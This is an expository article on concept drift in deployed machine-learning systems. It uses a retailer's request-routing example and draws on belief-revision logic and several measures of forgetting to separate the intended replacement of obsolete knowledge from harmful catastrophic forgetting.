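# Concept drift in deployed learning systems: distinguishing intentional replacement of old knowledge from harmful loss

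## Background: models in a changing world

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces a learning system's data. When fraudsters switch to new tricks or a shop rewrites its returns policy, a system trained on last year's examples gets some answers wrong, though most of its other answers are usually still correct. The people who run it would like to replace the outdated answers and keep the rest. This is difficult because a trained system does not store its answers separately, so correcting one can spoil another. Age is a poor guide to which examples to discard, since an old example may still be correct.

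Knowledge that is no longer correct for the present is *obsolete*. *Harmful forgetting* is the loss of knowledge that remains correct and that the system will need again. ("Knowledge" is shorthand for whatever the system learned that shows up in its answers.)

### Deployed models and how they fail

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training fits those numbers to examples, most often pairs of an input and its correct answer (the label). The model is deployed once people rely on it for actual work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines deployment as "at least partial working operation", so a trial on a tenth of a firm's customers would qualify.

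Many teams train a model once, deploy it and leave its parameters alone. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the expectation behind this practice, which is that future data will closely resemble the training data. When the data change, the model becomes outdated because it keeps giving the answers that suited the old data.

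The remedy is more training. *Retraining* replaces the old model with a new one, which engineers can train from scratch or from the old model's parameters (*fine-tuning*). Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, note that retraining requires computing, experts' time, and collecting and cleaning data, and that deploying any new model adds risk. *Incremental updating* adjusts the running model after each new example. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe this as a loop in which the model predicts, the true label later arrives and reveals any error, and the learning algorithm uses the example to adjust the model. The loop depends on labels, which according to Rao and colleagues are often late, expensive or missing for deployed systems.

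The harm from staleness depends heavily on whether the model learns between retrains. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated the delays in real retraining, when the old model keeps serving predictions while engineers train and deploy the new one. The study covered 3,933 runs. When models stayed fixed between retrains, the choice of rule for when to retrain changed accuracy after a drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. When models updated incrementally after every example, no rule beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. The incremental result comes from a simple linear classifier that received every true label immediately, so it may not carry over to a large neural network. The study also scored models only on the data arriving at the time, so a model could lose old knowledge that was still correct without lowering its score, unless the incoming data required that knowledge.

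That kind of loss is the opposite of going stale, and it can be severe in neural networks. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the rapid loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data alone. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training moves the parameters toward values that suit the new task, and so probably away from the values that suited the old one. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, because the effects of many small adjustments on earlier tasks could cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting in simple networks after only a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on a mix of examples from the two, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

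For this reason, van de Ven and colleagues report, firms tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data, despite the expense. Under drift, however, this means training on some examples whose labels were correct when recorded but are now wrong.

Language models also forget when they are trained on new text. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models during this continued training. They found that most of the forgetting occurred in the output embeddings of words that were rare in the new text. Output embeddings are the numbers a model uses to score each word or word fragment as the next one. These models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, but in models of up to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting wherever training was stable.

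Protecting a system against forgetting often makes it less able to learn new things. Researchers call this trade-off between *stability* (the ability to keep what a system has learned) and *plasticity* (the ability to learn something new) the stability-plasticity dilemma, a name that goes back to work by Grossberg and Carpenter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns against confusing stability with immutability. A system that cannot change may keep its earlier abilities, but it also keeps its mistakes and can learn nothing further. Plasticity can also decline on its own as changes from earlier learning accumulate. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off outside a model's parameters, in some language-model agents that adapt mostly by consulting external notes and records.

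### What it means for data to drift

Write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pairing of the two. If P₀ is the distribution at an earlier time and P₁ the distribution at a later one, then Gama and colleagues define concept drift as a difference between them for at least some X:

P₀(X, Y) ≠ P₁(X, Y)

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Data drifts exactly when it depends statistically on time, meaning that an example's date helps to predict its contents.

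The joint distribution of inputs and answers is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) is the probability of each input and P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that drift can occur in either factor or both. *Real drift* is a change in P(Y | X), so the correct answer for a given input changes. *Virtual drift* is a change in P(X) while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

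Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference between virtual and real drift with someone who follows property news while looking for an apartment. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader and articles about holiday homes are not. If the news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, the inputs look different but the same subjects remain relevant, which is virtual drift. Real drift occurs when the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. Articles about holiday homes are now relevant and those about dwelling houses no longer are, even if the articles have not changed.

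Researchers have used "virtual drift" in several incompatible ways. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from real drift by checking whether inputs already seen keep their correct answers after the change. If they do, the model may still need work. Its inputs can shift to a region where it had few examples and learned only a rough rule, and its accuracy then falls even though the correct answers have not changed. In other cases, the shift may have little effect. Dasari examined a public set of 590,000 transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted markedly by the later half, yet fraud detection did not consistently get worse. Real drift, by definition, makes some old answers wrong. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) proposes "replacement learning" for real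 drift and "supplemental learning" for virtual drift.

Drift also differs in its pattern over time, and Gama and colleagues again give everyday examples. *Abrupt* drift happens at one moment, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. In *incremental* drift the distribution moves smoothly through in-between states, as when a sensor slowly wears out and becomes less accurate. In *gradual* drift old and new data alternate for a time. The property reader might turn to holiday homes but keep going back to dwelling houses for a while. *Recurring* drift brings back an earlier distribution, like the holiday-season rise in spending that Khan and Sadaoui (2026) mention in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. This makes it risky to discard old knowledge, because an answer that is wrong in January may be right again in December. Khan and Sadaoui also note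 that some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift, and *gradual change* is a convenient name for slow change in any form.

### Two research traditions

Two groups of researchers have worked on changing data for decades, with nearly opposite habits.

Researchers in *data-stream mining* (which Cossu and colleagues call streaming machine learning) want a model that adapts quickly. Their models see each example once, under tight limits on memory and time, and must be ready to predict at any moment. They usually test the model on each example before training it on that example, so the test measures only current performance. According to Lu and colleagues, most work on adaptation aims for the smallest drop in accuracy and the fastest recovery. Researchers in this field treat old data as potentially misleading. After a drift, a streaming system often discards what it learned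 before and has to relearn an old pattern from scratch if it returns. Work on recurring drift is an exception, because it tries to find and reuse the earlier pattern that best fits the present.

Researchers in *continual learning* start from the problem of catastrophic forgetting and treat old data as still valid. A standard exercise uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A network learns to recognize 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and must still recognize all ten at the end. Without protection against forgetting, it scores close to zero on the earlier digits. Retention is the right goal in this exercise because the correct label for each image never changes. Cossu and colleagues observe that continual-learning research rarely includes real drift.

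One experiment tested methods from both traditions on two streams of MNIST digits to see how each performs outside the setting it was designed for. In the virtual-drift stream, the task was always to classify digits as odd or even, but new pairs of digits kept replacing the old ones. In the real-drift stream, all ten digits were present throughout, but the task kept changing. There were five tasks in all, starting with whether a digit is odd or even, then whether it is above four. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

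Under virtual drift, a network with *replay*, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data, averaged 0.94 on all data seen so far. An unprotected network averaged 0.46, and an adaptive random forest, a streaming method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.40. Under real drift, every method scored between 0.24 and 0.27.

All the models scored low on real drift. This was unavoidable because the correct label for the same picture could reverse when the question changed, and the models had no indication of which question applied. Even a model that had perfectly replaced its old answers would do badly on an average that includes the old questions. Performance on the question being asked at the time is more informative. On that measure, the network with replay did poorly because its stored examples carried labels from earlier questions, which contradicted the new ones. The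 forest, which was not tied to earlier labels, adapted well.

Deployed systems seldom face such clear-cut changes. A new question in this experiment could change the rule for any of the ten digits, whereas a firm's policy change typically alters the correct answer for only some inputs.

### An example: routing customer requests

Suppose a retailer uses a model to send each customer request to the right team. Returns make up 60% of the traffic, deliveries 35% and product recalls 5%, and the model is 95% accurate on each. Then the retailer changes its returns policy, and many return requests now belong with a different team. The rules for deliveries and recalls stay the same.

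Accuracy on returns falls to 50%, so with the usual mix of traffic, overall accuracy is 0.60 × 50% + 0.35 × 95% + 0.05 × 95% = 68%. This is real drift in one part of the traffic. The engineers retrain the model on recent requests with up-to-date labels. No product is under recall during those weeks, so the new training data contain no recall requests, which adds virtual drift to the real drift.

| Request type | Share of traffic | Correct routing | Accuracy before the policy change | Accuracy after the policy change | Accuracy after retraining |
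|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 60% | changed | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Deliveries | 35% | unchanged | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recalls | 5% | unchanged | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All requests | 100% | | 95% | 68% | 92.25% |

Retraining replaces the obsolete answers on returns and, as a side effect, damages the answers on recalls. This may happen because a message about sending back a recalled heater reads much like an ordinary return, and the new training data had no recall examples to teach the model the difference.

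The retailer's monitor measures the share of incoming requests that the model routes correctly. While no recalls arrive, this share is 95%, the same as before the policy change. When recalls resume, it falls to 92.25%, still far above 68%. Out of 10,000 requests with the usual mix, 500 concern recalls. The old model sent 25 of those to the wrong team, and the retrained one sends 300.

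## When is a piece of knowledge obsolete?

When the retailer retrained its model on recent requests, the model lost routes that the new policy had made wrong and others that were still right. Both kinds came from old data, so to tell them apart, the engineers have to check what period each old answer covers and whether it still holds.

### Four cases

Suppose that returns went to the store team until the policy changed, and now go to the warehouse team. The old data could support all of these rules:

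| What the system learned | Is it correct now? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns go to the store team. | No, because the policy changed. | Replace it. |
| Last spring, returns went to the store team. | Yes, and it always will be. | Keep it, with its date. |
| Recalls go to the safety team. | Yes, although no recall requests are arriving. | Keep it. |
| Returned gifts go to the holiday desk. | Not in January, but it will be again in December. | Set it aside for December. |

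Only the undated rule about the store team needs to be replaced. The dated version is a fact about last spring, and the retailer may need it when a customer disputes a refund from that time. The recall rule still holds, and a month without recalls is no evidence against it.

The holiday rule, "returned gifts go to the holiday desk", is harder to classify. It is obsolete in January, but deleting it would cause errors the next December. Adding the condition to the rule solves this problem. "In December, returned gifts go to the holiday desk" is correct all year, as long as the retailer keeps a holiday desk. Rules go out of date because they omit a time or a condition, which makes them claims about the present.

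A model that receives only the text of a request gives the same answer to that text whatever the date or season, so learning the warehouse rule displaces the store rule. The engineers have to preserve the history elsewhere, for example in a log, or add the date to the model's input.

### Dated and undated facts

Language models learn millions of such claims from text. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, sort them by comparing the text on which a model first trained with newer text on which its training continues. They define three categories:

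- Time-invariant knowledge appears in the old text and has no possibility of conflicting with the new text. An example is Barack Obama's birthplace.
- Outdated knowledge is information on which the old and new texts conflict. The old text may have Obama as the US president and the new text Joe Biden.
- New knowledge appears only in the new text.

Dated facts are a good test of these definitions. Cristiano Ronaldo's current team is outdated knowledge, because the answer changed from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021. Jang and colleagues classify the team he played for in 2010 as time-invariant, because the date fixes the answer. This seems right, but it makes the category depend on how one reads a sentence. The sentence "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" on a 2019 web page is outdated as a statement about today but permanently true as a statement about 2019. A model that trains on the sentence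 without the page's date can learn only the undated reading.

A claim about a specific date doesn't become false when the world later changes, but it may have been wrong from the start. If the old text gave the wrong team for 2010 and the new text corrects it, the two conflict, so the old answer counts as "outdated" under the definition above even though it was never true. A mistake in the new text would also make a correct old answer count as outdated.

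Some facts fit none of these categories. If a player stayed at one club throughout, the player's club is not time-invariant, because it could have changed. It is not outdated, because the old and new texts agree, and it is not new, because the old text contained it. The retailer's recall rule also could have changed but did not. Such facts matter a great deal here because a system that updates too readily will damage them. Jang and colleagues tested retention on 28 kinds of time-invariant relation, which they picked by hand, so a model could pass their test and still wrongly report that a player who stayed had changed clubs.

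### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

An answer that is wrong today may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right until the world changed. Logicians have separate theories for the two cases. *Belief revision* deals with new information about an unchanged world, and *belief update* deals with changes in the world itself.

The standard theory of revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences logically imply. Revision adds a new sentence and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates, which in words are as follows:

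- Closure: the revised set contains all its own logical consequences.
- Success: it contains the new sentence.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing that the old beliefs and the new sentence do not jointly imply.
- Vacuity: if the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the old beliefs all stay.
- Consistency: the revised set is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision, however they are worded.

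Two supplementary postulates cover revision by a pair of sentences. If the second sentence is consistent with the result of revising by the first, then revising by both at once gives the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second.

In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that these postulates need drastic changes to describe update. Their examples of update include a 5% raise in an employee's salary and the effects of a robot's actions. The main problem is the vacuity postulate, as a standard example shows.

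Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both, and then learns that there is a book. This is a case of revision. The news is consistent with the old beliefs, so by vacuity they all stay, including the belief that there is only one item. The person correctly concludes that there is no magazine.

Suppose instead that a robot has since put a book on the table. "There is a book on the table" is still consistent with the old beliefs, so vacuity would again rule out the magazine, even though putting down a book does not remove a magazine. Katsuno and Mendelzon therefore update each possibility separately, changing it only as much as needed to make the new information true. If the table held only a book, it still does, and if it held only a magazine, it now holds both. The person should believe that there is a book and remain unsure whether there is also a magazine.

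The belief that there is exactly one item has become unsafe, although the new information did not contradict it. A system that drops old beliefs only when new data contradict them would therefore keep it. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Exactly one item at time 1" then holds under both revision and update. Revision adds "a book at time 1", which rules out a magazine at that time, while update adds "a book at time 2", which does not rule one out.

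Update replaces the vacuity postulate with a weaker one, under which learning something already believed changes nothing. Update also cannot recover from contradictory beliefs (Fermé and Hansson, 2018, *Alternative Operations of Change*), because it works by altering possible situations and contradictory beliefs leave none to alter.

Researchers disagree about how deep the difference between revision and update goes. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, finds that six of the eight postulates for revision also hold for update, and that the other two are stronger versions of postulates for one form of update. This count leaves out the rule of taking each possibility separately, which Bonanno treats as part of the interpretation. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (1999), trace much of the difference to language.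 "The block is on the table" can become false, but adding "at time 0" fixes its truth value permanently. When they rewrote an update system in dated sentences, it met nearly all their requirements for revision.

One event can require both operations. Schwering, Lakemeyer and Pagnucco (2017) describe a robot that drops a box. The fall may break whatever is inside, which is a change in the world. The robot also learns from the clinking noise that the box was not empty, which corrects an earlier belief.

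Whether an old label was always wrong or has become wrong, the model should learn the new answer for future requests. The retailer needs the distinction to decide what to do with its old data. If the policy changed in June, labels from May are still correct for May. If the labels were wrong from the start, the May records need correcting too, and other labels from the same annotator become suspect. The encyclopedia has an example of doubt spreading this way. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel. The reader gives up both beliefs, without any evidence that either is false.

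### What update assumes

Friedman and Halpern object that Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory depends on strong assumptions about how the world changes and how people learn of it. In their main example, about a borrowed car, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank at time 1 and is indoors at time 2. At time 3 she comes out and finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full.

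The natural explanation may be that her husband, who also has keys, took the car out while she was indoors. Under update, she instead concludes that the fuel vanished between times 3 and 4. Update works only from her current beliefs, and at time 3 she still believed the tank was full, so it must place the change after time 3 and cannot correct what she believed about time 2. Friedman and Halpern grant that this result comes partly from how they model update, since the original theory describes single changes rather than sequences.

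Late labels can also lead engineers to misdate a change. If the returns policy changed in April but the first labels that contradict the old rule arrive in June, engineers may date the change to June. Every April and May example that still carries the old answer would then be wrong even for its own time.

Update also assumes that any situation can turn into any other. Suppose someone thinks James Bond may be dead, and then sees him alive. Update changes each possibility to fit the new observation, so the possibility that Bond was dead becomes one in which he came back to life. The sensible response is to conclude that he was never dead. When a change is impossible, an observation that seems to show it is evidence that an old belief was mistaken.

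Another assumption, which revision shares, is that an observation provides no information beyond its content. Friedman and Halpern imagine someone who is often outdoors and hardly ever in the basement, where her children tend to leave the light on. When the basement light is on, she is usually outdoors. But if she sees the light on, she must be in the basement, and both theories miss this. The retailer would face a similar problem if its new labels came only from customer complaints. Those labels would contradict the model far more often than ordinary ones, even if no rule had changed.

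Friedman and Halpern prove that belief update keeps correct beliefs correct if each observation contains enough information about the latest change. They consider this condition plausible for databases, where a transaction can specify exactly what changed, but less plausible for many other uses in AI.

### The frame problem

Even when everyone agrees that something has changed, they still have to work out which other beliefs the change leaves untouched. AI researchers ran into this difficulty, which they call the frame problem, when they tried to describe actions in logic. Moving a table from one office to another changes its location, but not its color, its owner or the location of any other table, and nobody can list everything that stays the same.

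The AGM postulates, a set of formal requirements for rational belief revision, do not enforce the principle of changing as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an absurd method that satisfies them. Whenever a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, the method discards all of them and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Suppose a retailer revised its beliefs this way and learned a rule for returns that contradicted its old one. It would also lose its rules for deliveries and recalls, which would resemble catastrophic forgetting.

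Rohit Parikh proposed an additional requirement in 1999. It divides beliefs into groups that share no basic terms and allows new information to change only the groups whose terms it involves. Later work proved the requirement compatible with the AGM postulates. It would protect the delivery rules as long as they share no terms with the returns rules. It helps less within a group, because two beliefs can share terms without changing together.

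In Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, whether old knowledge is obsolete depends on what caused the change. One first looks for the most plausible event that could explain the new information, then works out what else that event would change. Boutilier's example is an employee, Fred, who earns $40,000 at a certain job level and works in either Purchasing or Finance. A database then records that Fred's salary is $50,000. In Purchasing, large raises without promotion are common, so his job level probably stays the same. In Finance, such a raise usually comes with a promotion, so the same new salary means his old job level is probably obsolete too.

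Inferring a likely cause for one event can also make other beliefs obsolete before any data contradict them. In another of Boutilier's examples, a truck is late reaching a warehouse, and the most plausible explanation is snow on its route. Warehouse staff should then expect other trucks on that route to be late, even without reports on them. If one of those trucks arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation, and the original schedule for the others becomes believable again.

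Why someone held a belief can also affect what else must change when they give it up. The encyclopedia describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, both would have said that the party would support the subsidy and that Smith would vote for it. Testing a model's current answers may likewise not show which of them should change together.

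### The argument from contradiction

It is natural to reason that new data contradict an old belief, so the old belief is obsolete. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

1. The system learned that the correct answer to some input is A.
2. New data give the answer B for the same input.
3. A and B cannot both be correct for that input.
4. The new data are correct.
5. A used to be correct.

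Therefore, A is obsolete.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. If only the last one fails, A was wrong from the start, and the system should still replace it. The premises that A and B exclude each other and that the new data are correct deserve more suspicion, because if either fails, the system may replace a correct answer.

Noise is the simplest reason for new data to be wrong. Suppose that a request can go to one of two teams and that annotators mislabel 5% of requests at random. Out of 1,000 new labels for a rule that has not changed, about 50 will contradict it. Suppose also that any given rule has a 1% chance of having changed in the past month. After one contradicting label, the probability that the rule has changed is

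(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

After one contradicting label, the old rule is therefore probably still correct. A second in a row raises the probability that the rule is obsolete to 78%, and a third raises it to 99%.

This calculation treats the errors as independent. If a faulty form assigns every return to the wrong team, the labels will agree with one another and all be wrong, and counting them will only increase the engineers' confidence in a mistake. (An attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose.)

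Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory, like AGM, assumes that new information is correct. In AGM this is the success postulate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most controversial of the six. Other theories allow someone to reject new information. *Semi-revision* accepts a new sentence that contradicts old beliefs only if it has more epistemic value than they do. *Selective revision* can accept part of the new information. Makinson's *screened revision* protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them, so it would also keep a core belief that had become obsolete. All of these require some judgment of how far to trust the old beliefs and the new information, and knowing which is newer is not enough to make that judgment.

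Two rules that hold in different contexts can look contradictory when the data omit the context. This happened in the MNIST experiment described earlier, where one image could have opposite labels because the question had changed. Suppose that the retailer sends domestic returns to the warehouse team and foreign returns to an export team, and that the model does not see the customer's country. At first 90% of returns are domestic, so the export team is correct for 10% of them. During a sale abroad, only 30% are domestic, and the export team is correct for 70%. With C for the country, the probability of each answer given the text is

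P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C) × P(C | X),

where the sum runs over the possible countries. P(Y | X) has changed, so for this model the drift is real. But P(Y | X, C) has not changed, and neither rule is obsolete.

If the model replaces "warehouse" with "export" for every return, it will be right more often during the sale. When domestic returns go back to 90% after the sale, it will send all of them to the wrong team. If the engineers add the country to the input instead, the same shift becomes virtual drift, and the model can keep both rules.

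## When is forgetting harmful?

A model that can keep both rules may still lose others in later training, so engineers need to know which losses matter. Losing the recall rule would be harmful, but the store-team rule is obsolete and can be lost safely.

Researchers have measured forgetting by a model's scores on old tests, by the consistency of its predictions, and by its loss of information useful for predicting future data. Only the last measure distinguishes harmful loss from intentional replacement of old knowledge, and it is the hardest to calculate.

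### Scores on old tests

*Backward transfer* is the change in a model's score on earlier tasks after it learns later ones. Suppose a model learns T tasks in turn, and let R(j, i) be its accuracy on task i just after it finishes learning task j. Then

backward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)],

where the sum runs over every task i before the last. A negative result means that the model got worse at the earlier tasks on average. (Some researchers use "backward transfer" only for improvements and call the losses forgetting.)

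In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first five classes fell from 93.30% to 66.94%, a backward transfer of −26.36 points. With Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep matching its own earlier outputs, accuracy fell only from 91.36% to 90.82%, a backward transfer of −0.54 points. No photograph changed its class between the two tasks, so the loss of accuracy was harmful in both runs.

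Under real drift, a falling score can be good news. Suppose the retailer's model first learns returns under the old policy, then recalls, then returns under the new policy, and that it scored 95% on each of the first two tasks when it learned them. Here are four models it might become, scored on the original tests with their original labels:

| What the model does | Old returns test | Recalls test | Backward transfer |
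|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the new policy and keeps recalls | 0% | 95% | −47.5 points |
| Learns the new policy and damages recalls | 0% | 40% | −75 points |
| Ignores the new policy and keeps recalls | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Ignores the new policy and damages recalls | 95% | 40% | −27.5 points |

The old returns test still lists the store team as the correct answer, so the model in the top row, which did everything right, scores worse than the model in the bottom row, which did everything wrong.

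The engineers could relabel the old tests under the current policy or score the model only on a *stable set* of test items whose answers have not changed. Stable sets are also useful for checking language models after an update. On recalls alone, the model in the top row loses nothing and the model below it loses 55 points. Both methods work only if the engineers know which answers have changed.

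Even with correct labels, a score may not show forgetting. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, object that such scores mix losses with gains. If new training improves some old answers and ruins an equal number of others, the average stays the same. Accuracy also doesn't reflect some changes in a model's predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the model's confidence in the correct answer could fall from 99% to 51% without changing its accuracy.

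### Predictive self-consistency

Sanati and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to any learner and would not count "justified updates that change beliefs" as forgetting. Their solution is to leave real new data out of the measurement. They ask what happens when a model trains on answers that it already expects:

1. Record the model's current predictions.
2. Make many copies of the model.
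3. Give each copy an input, draw an answer at random from the copy's own predicted probabilities, and train the copy on that answer as if it were real.
4. Repeat the previous step until each copy has made k updates.
5. Average the predictions of all the copies and compare the result with the record.

The answers in this procedure contain no news for the model, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they move, the training method has lost something. Write Z for the state of the model, which includes its parameters and anything else that affects its predictions, and Z′ for the state of a copy after its k updates. The model is *self-consistent* if

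q(future | Z) = E[q(future | Z′)],

where q is the predicted distribution of future data and E is the average over copies. The *propensity to forget* is the distance between the two sides. For classifiers, Sanati and colleagues measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match.

For example, suppose someone starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees one head. They should put the probability of another head at 2/3. If they imagine the next flip, it is a head with probability 2/3, which would raise their estimate to 3/4, or a tail with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2. The average estimate after the imagined flip is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as before.

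Now take someone who remembers only the latest flip and always gives a 90% chance that it will repeat. After a head, the probability of another head is 0.9. The average after one imagined flip is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so the estimate has moved although nothing was learned. (These sums check only one future flip, while the definition covers the whole future sequence.)

The person in the 2/3 example was using Bayes' rule, and Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new data under that hypothesis, then divides by the learner's overall probability for the data. Averaging over imagined data multiplies by that overall probability, so the division cancels and the average equals the original weight.

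The proof assumes that the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly and predicts by averaging over its hypotheses, weighted by its current beliefs. The learner's present state must also contain everything from its past states that matters to its predictions. The remaining assumptions are technical and keep the probabilities finite and allow the averages to be taken in any order. Learners that use common approximations to Bayes' rule violate the first assumption, so they can forget.

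The proof does not require the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers, which limits what the theorem implies about drift. Suppose the Bayesian coin-watcher sees 90 heads and 10 tails, and then someone secretly swaps the coin. After 20 tails in a row, the watcher still puts the probability of heads at 91/122, or about 75%. The watcher has forgotten nothing but adapts far too slowly, because none of its hypotheses allows for a swap. A Bayesian that allowed for swaps would adapt faster, and its propensity to forget would also be zero.

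Sanati and colleagues test their definition on imaginary cases. A Bayesian program searching for the lowest value of a function does not forget when it finds a new low, although its predictions change. A five-bit memory that discards old bits to make room for new ones does forget. A learner that never updates does not forget, so a frozen copy of the retailer's old model would get a perfect result under this definition even though it would send returns to the wrong team.

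The measure also doesn't depend on whether a belief is true. The imagined answers come from the model's own predictions, including obsolete ones, so eroding the store rule counts as forgetting just as eroding the recall rule does. This is because Sanati and colleagues deliberately define forgetting as a property of the learner alone. The retailer can therefore use the measure to compare how much a model forgets under different training methods, but not to determine whether a particular loss was harmful.

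They applied the measure to small neural networks, using 1,000 copies and up to 40 updates per copy. One network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points in two stages, with 100 examples in each. Its propensity to forget jumped at the switch between stages. Networks also forgot when the data distribution never changed. In a task with 40 training examples, increasing the batch size (the number of examples in each update) reduced forgetting up to a batch size of 10. Beyond that, forgetting leveled off above zero.

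Systems that forgot less did not always learn better. In the same task, forgetting rose with momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into the next, yet training was most efficient at the high value of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, two types of image network forgot more than two simpler models but were more accurate. In a pole-balancing game, a program that learned from stored experience did best with a medium-sized store. With a small one it kept overwriting what it had learned, and with a very large one it kept training on outdated experience.

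Sanati and colleagues conclude that practical learners need to forget in order to adapt. Their experiments show that a system can learn well while forgetting a lot, but they do not establish that forgetting caused the improvement, because an image network differs from a simpler model in many ways besides how much it forgets.

### Information about the future

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) defines forgetting in terms of what a learner will need. On this account, losing information about the past is harmless if that information would never have helped again.

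Their definition uses conditional mutual information. I(A; B | C) is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already has C. Let the old state be everything the learner retains before an update, and the new state everything it retains afterward. The observation is the data that prompted the update. Then

forgetting = I(future; old state | new state, observation)

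failure to learn = I(future; observation | new state).

Forgetting is the amount of useful information that was in the old state but is now in neither the new state nor the observation. Failure to learn, which Kumar and colleagues call *implasticity*, is the amount of useful information in the observation that the new state lacks. If the process is statistically stable over time and each input is independent of the past, the two amounts add up to the long-run prediction error that missing information causes. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, prove a similar result for averages over time without those conditions.

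Suppose a learner has stored two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone will ask for bit A with probability 0.3 and will never ask for bit B, and nothing else will reveal them. If the learner drops bit A, there is a 30% chance that it will later face a question with one full bit of uncertainty about the answer. The cost of dropping it is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 bits.

Dropping bit B costs nothing. A test of everything the learner once stored would count both losses equally.

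Then bit C arrives, and someone will ask for it with probability 0.5. If the learner has room for two bits, it should overwrite bit B, which loses nothing. If it has room for only one and is holding bit A, it can drop A and lose 0.3 bits by forgetting, or ignore C and lose 0.5 bits by failing to learn. It should drop A, even though A is still correct and may be needed.

This definition gives sensible results for the retailer. The recall rule and the December rule for returned gifts both carry information about future requests, so losing either counts as forgetting, even while no such requests arrive. Losing the store rule does not count, because it carries no information about where future returns should go.

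It also separates forgetting from mere change. Kumar and colleagues analyze a learner that tracks a slowly varying number from noisy readings, moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each reading. If it stores the estimate with unlimited precision, it never forgets, because anyone could work out the old estimate from the new one and the latest reading. If it has to round the estimate, it permanently loses some information. Larger steps then generally increase forgetting and reduce failure to learn, and the best step is smaller when the number varies more slowly.

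The drawback is that the definition depends on the probabilities of future events, which Kumar and colleagues treat as the designer's judgment. Two engineers who disagree about how often products will be recalled will therefore disagree about how much the same model has forgotten.

### Should a limited learner forget?

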